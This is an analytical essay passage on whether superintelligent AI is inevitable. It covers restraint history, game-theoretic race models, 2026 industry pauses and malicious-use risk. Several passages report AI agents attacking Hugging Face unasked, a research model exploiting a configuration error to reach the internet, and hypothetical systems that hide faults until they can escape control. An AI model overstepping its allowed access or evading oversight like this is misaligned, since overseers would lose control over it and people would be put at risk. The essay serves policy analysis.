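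Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. This gap was short, but Drago points out that it followed several decisions with no obvious commercial motive. Google published the transformer, the design such models depend on, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. It is hard to know how long the gap would have been if Google had kept the design secret. AI might also have developed sooner. Maas suggests that early hardware and funding favored symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, and that this may have held back neural networks by decades. If the date can move by decades, people who want time to prepare have a good reason to try to influence it.

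### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilization had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities with rectangular street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same design.

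Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues count among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, but nobody there used them for transport, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them over 60 miles long. Historians often say this was because the region had no animals that could pull a cart. Drago isn't convinced, since people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but made them carry loads on their backs.

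The toys support part of the Mechanize argument, because they show that Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently. But they count against the further claim that a society will put an efficient invention to use. This objection would be stronger if Drago could estimate how much labor wheelbarrows would have saved on local terrain, because if they would have saved very little, the Maya may have had no good use for the wheel.

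Both sides choose examples that support their view. The Spaniards and the Aztecs both had street grids, but only the Spaniards had ships that could cross an ocean. Octopuses and humans evolved similar eyes, but Drago points out that spiders have eight eyes and humans can't fly. A fairer test would list technologies in advance and count how many isolated societies developed each one.

It is also unclear how much this applies to AI companies, which are not isolated. They hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. A society can go without carts for a thousand years if its neighbors have none either, but a company may fail within two years if its rivals have a better product. AI developers are therefore probably under stronger pressure than the Maya were. But companies and governments that are in contact can also make agreements with each other, which isolated societies can't do.

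### The record of restraint

The premise that restraint fails against powerful technologies matters most for AI, and Barnett and colleagues support it with several historical examples. Catholic monarchs tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but efforts to restrict it collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

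In all three cases the technology already existed, and governments were trying to stop people from copying or using it. Preventing a technology that nobody has built yet may be easier if building it takes rare equipment and a lot of money. Efforts to prevent copying also don't always fail quickly. China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had good reason to want it.

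Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that people appear to have successfully rejected. Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they could burn coal and gas instead at a similar cost. The US Navy's choices fit this explanation, since it kept nuclear reactors in its submarines, where no other power source could keep a crew under water for months. The second technology is human cloning, which nobody has developed although it has been feasible for about a generation. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a real competitive advantage. This is plausible, since clones would first have to grow up, but people have still so far declined a technology that might have given them large benefits later.

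Maas gives the longest list of successes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, and treaties ended Vietnam War-era attempts to control the weather. In the early 1990s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, canceled a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

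How much these cases show depends on why people abandoned the technology. An air force doesn't give up an overwhelming advantage when it abandons an expensive aircraft that might irradiate its own crew. The Verfassungsblog essay acknowledges that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable, too costly or redundant, and others because of political infighting. In a few cases, though, concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive. Some of the explanations are open to doubt. Maas says early electric cars lost out partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the limits of early batteries could explain much of the decline. Maas describes his larger collection of about 160 cases as preliminary and says many need much more investigation.

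He also warns that people tend to underestimate how often restraint works. Canceled projects are less well known than the weapons that states built, and when a state gives up a powerful technology, observers often assume afterward that it could never have worked. He is right that this biases the record, but the size of the bias is unknown, and a collection that sets out to find cases of restraint has the opposite bias.

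Nuclear weapons are a better test, because Barnett and colleagues use them as their main example of a technology with no substitute. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. But Maas reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they began or considered. Barnett and colleagues could answer that some of these states did have a substitute, because an ally's bombs protected them. Either way, restraint limited how many countries have nuclear weapons but did not prevent the weapons from existing. Such a limit is valuable against malicious use, because fewer owners means fewer people who could cause a disaster. It would not be enough for superintelligent AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single builder could kill everyone.

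Biological weapons have a mixed record. Maas counts several programs that states slowed down or that never became very effective, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge program after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so other governments had no reliable way to find out.

Drago objects that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, supporters of the position can say that it gave a decisive advantage, and if people don't, supporters can say that the advantage wasn't decisive or that more time is needed. He has a point about Barnett and colleagues' treatment of cloning, because "one generation is too soon to tell" could become "two generations is too soon to tell". But the premise could be tested by estimating a technology's advantage before anyone knows whether people will adopt it, and by setting a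 deadline for adoption. Abandoned nuclear programs would then be evidence against the premise, and the failure to control encryption would be evidence for it.

Maas doesn't expect restraint on AI to be easy. States abandoned a technology more easily when its development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features missing or weaker in AI, and thinks AI also lacks many of the features that made international weapons bans possible. This is a better reason to doubt that restraint will work than the example of the printing press, because it is based on what made past restraint succeed. It suggests that restraint is unlikely to work, but still possible.

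### Whether full automation has a substitute

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation gives an overwhelming advantage, using the example of cleaning a room. Someone could give a human cleaner better tools, or build a robot that cleans without help. The cleaner has to be in the room however good the tools are, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so a country that refuses to automate would soon fall far behind.

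The example explains why a firm might prefer robots, but it assumes that robots will be cheap and reliable enough. Barnett and colleagues also rely on the claim that machines can "in principle" perform any task, which doesn't establish when they will be able to do so at a competitive price. Nor does a case for automating most jobs show that virtually all of them will be automated. Voters might want human judges or teachers even if machines were cheaper, and a country that kept human judges would not necessarily fall far behind one that replaced them.

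Drago thinks that people can develop competitive AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. His model is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years while it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. It now competes on cost. He expects many people to pay for tools that help them keep their jobs. He also argues that AI companies depend on a small number of exceptional researchers, who could choose to work on such tools.

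Renewable energy is a good example of people changing which technology wins. But solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, so a grid operator can use either. Assistive AI would have to compete with systems whose main selling point is that they don't need a worker. Drago may be right that it can compete for a long time, but he needs evidence about costs that can't be found in the history of energy. Researchers' bargaining power could also disappear if AI systems took over AI research. Drago himself worries that people will lose their influence as consumers once machines have replaced enough of them, and he wants to act before that happens.

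He is less convincing when he argues that the founders of Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit engineers if they really thought full automation was inevitable. This is close to the idle argument that Chrysippus rejected. An event may be certain to happen and still happen only because people work on it, and someone can also want it to happen sooner. Barnett and colleagues say they want to speed up automation, but in saying so they concede that people can affect its date, which is at odds with the title of their essay.

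### What people can still change

Even if somebody is certain to develop a particular technology, people might still be able to change when it arrives, what else exists by then, how it works, who controls it and what they do with it.

Differential technological development aims to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose people will be able to make an extremely dangerous virus from 2035, a reliable defense will arrive in 2040, and each year in between carries a 4% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If extra funding brings the defense forward to 2037, the risk falls to 1 − 0.96², or about 8%. Both technologies arrive in either case, but whether a catastrophe happens is not fixed, because its probability depends on the funding.

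Drago gives computer security as an example, and sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defense. But some tools do both. A program that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner fix them and a criminal exploit them, so its developers have to get it to the owner first. Drago's other example, the race to the moon, shows that a government can develop a technology long before the market would have. But competition between two superpowers drove that race, so it is weak evidence that people can steer technology against competitive pressure.

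The form a technology takes can matter more than when it arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim applies to superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods. Even if somebody is certain to build superintelligent AI eventually, they won't necessarily use such methods.

On the use of technology, Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door. People decide to open it when they invent something, and then decide whether to walk through. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. His decision mattered even though nuclear weapons had already existed for 38 years.

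Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, since his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. His case also doesn't show that one person could have prevented the invention of nuclear weapons. For many inventions, individual decisions may average out in the long run, as a determinist might argue, because if one person fails, another can try again. But a decision that leads to a nuclear war that destroys civilization won't average out in this way, because there may be no later decisions to offset it.

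### "It is coming, but we can shape it"

Many people combine the two views, saying that superintelligent AI is coming whatever anyone does but that how it turns out is up to us. Vinge held something like this about the Singularity. The position is consistent, though it can sound contradictory, because people can influence the effects of something they can't prevent, as parents can't stop a child from growing up but can influence what kind of adult she becomes.

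It is hard to explain why the pressures that make the arrival of advanced AI certain don't also determine how it turns out. Suppose companies must build superintelligent AI because any company that holds back will lose to its rivals. Then a company that spends six months on safety tests should also lose to one that doesn't. Competition strong enough to keep companies from stopping may also keep them from being careful.

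One answer is that some safety measures help a company compete. Customers don't want an AI system that ignores their instructions, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent this. This argument is strongest for faults that show up early and do little harm. It is weak for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control, because customers would have no complaints until it was too late.

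Another answer is that governments can impose the same safety rules on everyone, so that no company loses by following them. But governments that could agree on and enforce such rules might also be able to enforce a ban. A ban would be harder, because each country would have to give up the benefits of superintelligent AI as well as some speed, and would gain more by cheating. Someone could therefore reasonably think that common safety rules are achievable and a ban is unlikely, but it would be odd for someone confident in common rules to be certain that a ban is impossible.

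The ability to cooperate may also improve. Humanity rarely acts as a single group, but governments could develop better ways to check on each other, perhaps with the help of AI. They would have to do so before superintelligent AI arrived. Jedlička adds that societies push back, and he expects conflict and political movements to change the path. He criticizes recent scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI systems, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, because they depict a society that slides toward disaster with little opposition. He doesn't show that opposition would be strong enough or would come in time, but public resistance sometimes has large effects, as it did in the American retreat from nuclear power.

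A more defensible version of the mixed position is that superintelligent AI will probably arrive, but people can influence both how likely it is to arrive and what happens if it does. Someone who thinks it 90% likely to arrive on any realistic policy has good reason to prepare for it. Rounding 90% up to 100% would be a mistake, because she would then ignore policies that might prevent it or delay it until people know how to build it safely.

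## "If we do not build it, someone else will"

People who build advanced AI sometimes defend their work by saying that if they don't build it, someone else will. This prediction about other developers can be true without excusing the speaker. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle has still stolen it, even if he is right that someone else would have taken it by evening.

### When being replaceable is an excuse

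Suppose a manager asks an engineer to switch off a safety check, and the engineer knows that a colleague will do it tomorrow if she refuses. Her refusal would delay the change by a day at most, so someone who judges actions only by their results may think she has little reason to refuse. But she may still be responsible if she agrees. If two people independently put a fatal dose of poison in the same drink, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would be responsible for the murder. Each of ten companies could make the same excuse after causing a catastrophe that they could have prevented by acting together.

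An electrician who wires a data center seems much less responsible for what happens there than a researcher who designs the training method. The electrician is also easier to replace, but he is excused because he knows little about the AI system and has no control over its use. Those reasons would excuse him even if no one else could do the wiring.

Being replaceable matters more to how much good a refusal would do. A refusal achieves nothing only if the replacement starts as soon, works as well and takes the same risks, and nobody else changes course because of the refusal. A well-known researcher who resigns and explains why may persuade colleagues or alarm voters, and her replacement can't undo that.

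In late 2026, several writers argued about whether people at AI companies should stop work regardless of what their rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed the view that they should, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen and wants to keep a fallback that he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned about safety would build up a lead, then pause among themselves when AI is about to become extremely dangerous. They would use the time to make one system safe and release it just before the other companies catch up.

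Plan C assumes that a careful developer makes things better, because a more reckless one would otherwise get there first. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, partly because rivals copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

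Whether a careful company reduces the risk by joining the race depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose a reckless company with no serious competitor would build superintelligent AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful company could build it with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and would have a 50% chance of building it first if it joined the race. If competition makes the reckless company hurry and raises its risk to 25%, the total risk is half of 10% plus half of 25%, or 17.5%, so joining helps. If competition raises the reckless company's risk to 35%, the total is 22.5%, and the careful company should stay out. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would find it hard to estimate them impartially.

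Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström goes further, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, without waiting for competitors. This is persuasive if stopping would cause a delay, but it is less clear what his principle requires if stopping would put someone more dangerous in the lead, as Plan C's supporters fear.

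In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that developers elsewhere can reason in the same way. If everyone who believes "we are the good guys" speeds up, they all race, including those who are wrong about themselves. One developer may still be safer than the rest, but its confidence in its own good intentions is weak evidence of that, since its rivals are probably just as confident. Alexander, in a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), says he favors bargaining too. He wants a pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might not agree. The remaining disagreement is about what a developer should do if bargaining fails.

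### A race between two developers

Whether others would build it depends partly on what they expect each other to do. Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to pause work on more capable AI or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how good each developer thinks each outcome would be for itself.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
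|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 4 for each | 0 for Alder, 3 for Birch |
| **Alder races** | 3 for Alder, 0 for Birch | 2 for each |

Suppose Alder thinks Birch will pause with probability p. If Alder pauses, it gets 4 if Birch pauses and nothing if Birch races, so pausing is worth 4p on average. If Alder races, it gets 3 if Birch pauses and 2 if Birch races, so racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3.

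If each developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will pause, racing is worth 2.6 and pausing 2.4, so both race. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to be suspicious. If both had put the chance at 70%, pausing would have been worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, and both would have paused. The belief that others will race can be self-fulfilling, even though both developers prefer a joint pause to every other outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player lacks assurance about the other.

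Assurance is harder to get when there are more developers. Suppose Alder has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, and the pause fails if any of them races. The chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the threshold, so Alder would race even though each rival is very likely to pause.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is more than the 4p from not racing for every probability from 0 to 1, so Alder should race whatever it believes about Birch. The same is true for Birch, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In this case "someone else will" is a sound prediction, and better information about a rival's intentions wouldn't change either company's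 decision.

### Which game they are in

A developer that knew its rivals had stopped would stop too in an assurance game, but would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma. The best evidence of which game describes AI development would therefore be how a leading company behaves once it has proof that its competitors have paused, but no company appears to have had such proof.

Promises are weaker evidence. In both games, a developer that intends to race still gains if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to promise a pause that it won't carry out. Support for a law that binds everyone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of developer either, because both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Better evidence would be how much a company's planners think a lead is worth, how long they expect it to last, and whether they think the winner could control what it built. Opening training records to inspectors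 before rivals do is also better evidence than a promise, because the company gives up some chance to cheat.

Some developers may not want a joint pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone relevant. If he would not, the value of 4 for a joint pause is wrong in his case, and assurances about China would not be enough to make him stop. He might still want a joint slowdown, and the same two games can arise over how fast to develop AI.

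In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) predicts that if the leading companies paused now, trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks. His post is sponsored by Mechanize, a start-up whose founders argue that full automation is coming anyway, though he says his views are independent. His prediction is plausible if only the leaders pause, because the trailing companies could keep racing, but it doesn't apply to a pause that includes them.

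### How checks and penalties change the race

Fast detection can make cheating less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that inspectors would notice a secret race after a tenth of the period, and that the developer that had paused would then start racing too. Racing alone is now worth 5 for a tenth of the time and 2 for the rest, or 2.3 in total. Pausing alone is worth 0 for a tenth of the time and 2 for the rest, or 1.8. A developer therefore does better by pausing if the chance that the other will pause is above about 11%.

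This assumes that a short head start has no lasting effect. The assumption may fail if AI systems help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), because a small lead could then grow quickly and leave inspectors less time to catch a cheat. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

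A government can also penalize racing directly. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the chance of being caught is 30%, which lowers the value of racing by 3 on average. The value of racing alone falls from 5 to 2, and the value of racing together falls from 2 to −1. Pausing is now better whatever the other developer does, so the developers have to trust the enforcer but not each other.

Amodei's proposals contain both ideas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he asked companies to give outside experts access like an employee's, so that these "embedded evaluators" could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. He called this the key step for verifying any agreement on pace. In the November essay, he proposed a law that, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would let authorities block the training or release of models that fail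 to meet safety standards.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. But Mowshowitz reports that companies are giving evaluators less access than promised because the companies also want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators inside two American companies can't tell either company what a Chinese developer is doing. Amodei leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to a separate step, which he expects to be difficult.

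### Inevitability in the US Senate

Lawmakers could provide this kind of enforcement, but only if they think it is worth trying. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped the witnesses by the interests they represented and sorted short passages into themes. She identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it for the sake of national values.

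William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere. Sam Altman described a choice between giving society time to adapt and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that Altman didn't mention the option of not building it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. That reasonably describes why companies would not pause by themselves. But senators can help supply the missing rules and enforcers, so Blumenthal was partly predicting what the Senate would do.

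Leach argues that the belief in inevitability shaped how senators saw their role. Her quotations show senators appealing to this belief, but not that they got it from the witnesses. At the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Dally used the same image. Senators had also heard the opposite view. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified at the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed a pause, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months.

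The study has other limits. Leach doesn't report how often each theme came up, and she describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses. She also sees a contradiction in witnesses' claims that AI is inevitable yet so fragile that regulation could stall it. But the witnesses could consistently believe both that the technology will arrive somewhere and that American companies could lose their lead.

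### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to how capable its models are, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer in the assurance game would also drop such a pledge if it expected its rivals to race, so the change doesn't show whether Anthropic would pause if its rivals stopped racing.

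In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, which had less severe incidents, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

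Amodei then called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He distinguished this from a halt. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

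Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed from the public. Withholding a product can reduce malicious use by the public, but it does much less to protect against a system that escapes control inside the company that built it, as the summer's incidents illustrate.

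Governments were less willing. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump's refusal matters to companies because, in Amodei's view, some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. The White House has still pursued some safety measures. Amodei notes that it has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that an accord it issued recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators.

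OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

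On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He said the company would delay it again if progress was too slow. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using such models for this kind of research.

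Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that if the point of no return were six model generations away, the rule would delay it by 84 days. On the same assumption, the period Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait on its own. In either game, a developer that expected its rivals to carry on would make the same choice.

There is little evidence about whether rivals sped up during these pauses. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary and weak source, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If this is right, it suggests that Google didn't join Anthropic's delay. It doesn't show that Google took advantage of the delay, because Google probably began developing the models before it.

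### Able to stop, or only briefly

These events show that a leading developer can stop despite competition. OpenAI paused training twice in three months. Anthropic delayed a major model shortly before and after selling shares to the public, when it had an obvious reason to look fast. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither company collapsed or lost its leading position as a result, although the pauses were too short to test how a year-long pause would affect them.

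A less hopeful reading is that developers stop only for days or weeks, and only after something has gone wrong. Both of OpenAI's pauses fit this pattern. Anthropic's November delay fits it less well because Amodei says no safety or security incident caused it, though he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. None of the pauses was a full halt. Anthropic, for example, continued small-scale research during its delay and released two new models on November 9.

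Outsiders also can't confirm how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. But rivals can't check the pause, so it gives them little reason to think Anthropic will keep pausing and does little to bring them closer to the 2/3 threshold.

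Relying on incidents to prompt restraint is dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that after a small accident, people who profit from AI can present the problem as a fixable glitch, while after a near-existential one, it may be too late to regain control. A system that hides its faults until it is powerful may give no warning. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can treat a problem as a fixable glitch even when it takes the problem seriously. Its staff found specific flaws, repaired them and resumed training. That is sensible if the flaws were the main problem, but not if the company still doesn't understand why its models try to get out.

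Anthropic's January decision will be a better test than the pauses so far. If the company decides that its safeguards are still inadequate and extends the delay while its competitors keep training, it will have accepted a growing disadvantage without an accident forcing it to.

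## Does the spread of AI make a malicious catastrophe certain?

An agreement among the leading companies could end their race, but it wouldn't bind someone who has already downloaded a model and wants to use it to kill people. The argument that a malicious catastrophe is certain goes like this:

1. AI makes dangerous capabilities cheaper, and they spread to more and more people.
2. A few people want to cause mass death.
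3. So sooner or later one of them will have the means, and will succeed.

The second premise is hard to dispute. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction even if they were sure to be punished. Suppose one person in a million has this motive, and that having the motive is unrelated to having the skill to act on it. If 10,000 people have the skill, the expected number with both is 0.01. If AI gives the skill to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 100.

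The first premise is more open to doubt. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He wrote this before the current generation of AI models, and tests of those models show a clear rise in hacking ability. However, the tests don't measure how much damage small groups can do.

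Even if both premises are true, they don't by themselves make a malicious catastrophe certain. Defenses can improve too, so the yearly chance of a successful attack might fall fast enough that the total chance over time stays below 100%.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball by luck rather than by particular care.

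Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to keep quiet. A government could have closed every physics department, but the students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Hundreds of people might then each have destroyed a city.

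According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, and a few want to cause destruction. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so it need not be an existential catastrophe, for which Bostrom defines a stronger version of the hypothesis.

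The hypothesis is a conditional claim, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and its "unless" clause describes a way to avoid catastrophe. Bostrom says it doesn't imply that civilization is doomed. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Preventing such a catastrophe might require very unpleasant measures. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software that alerts the police to suspicious behavior. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He says little about the drawbacks but accepts that they must be weighed. One of them is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse, since a government that watches everyone could make itself almost impossible to remove. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis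 and still think that this surveillance is too dangerous.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass destruction would reduce the risk from such easy-to-use technologies by only 5% or 10%. If a single attacker could devastate the world, 4,000 willing attackers would be nearly as dangerous as 8,000. Rather than changing people's motives, he sees more promise in limiting access to the means, for example by licensing some biological work, although such limits protect against only some technologies.

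### When a small yearly risk becomes a certainty

Suppose the chance of a malicious catastrophe stays at 1% a year. The chance of getting through n years without one is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 years and about 0.004%, or one in 23,000, after 1,000 years. Given unlimited time, the catastrophe is certain. Cutting the risk to 0.1% a year only delays it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would then be about 37% after 1,000 years and almost zero after 10,000.

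The same reasoning shows that any house with a constant yearly chance of fire will burn down if it stands long enough, but nobody concludes that smoke alarms are useless. The long-run result matters more to people who worry about humanity's whole future, because they may care about a much longer period than a homeowner, who cares about the next few decades.

The result changes if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1% and halves every 20 years. The chance of never suffering the catastrophe, however long humanity lasts, is then

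(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01 × 2^(−1/20)) × (1 − 0.01 × 2^(−2/20)) × …

which comes to about 75%. The yearly risks add up to only about 0.29 in total, and seven-eighths of that falls in the first 60 years. The speed of the decline matters a great deal. If the risk takes 100 years to halve, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is only about 23%.

Now suppose the yearly risk halves every 20 years but can't fall below 0.1%, perhaps because some method of attack has no defense. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 30% after 1,000 years and close to zero after 10,000. The claim that someone will succeed sooner or later therefore depends on the yearly risk never falling below some minimum above zero.

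Even a risk with no floor can make a catastrophe certain if it falls too slowly. If the annual risk is 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third and so on, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. But the chance of avoiding it for a million years is about 87%, so this kind of certainty has little bearing on what anyone should do now.

Nobody knows the real yearly risk of a malicious catastrophe, and it could rise if dangerous capabilities spread faster than defenses improve. Whether a catastrophe is certain depends on whether people can keep lowering that risk, which depends partly on how much time defenders get.

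### How fast capabilities spread

Dangerous capabilities spread partly through open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its parameters private can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model after its release. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, notes that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even those that resist users who only type in requests.

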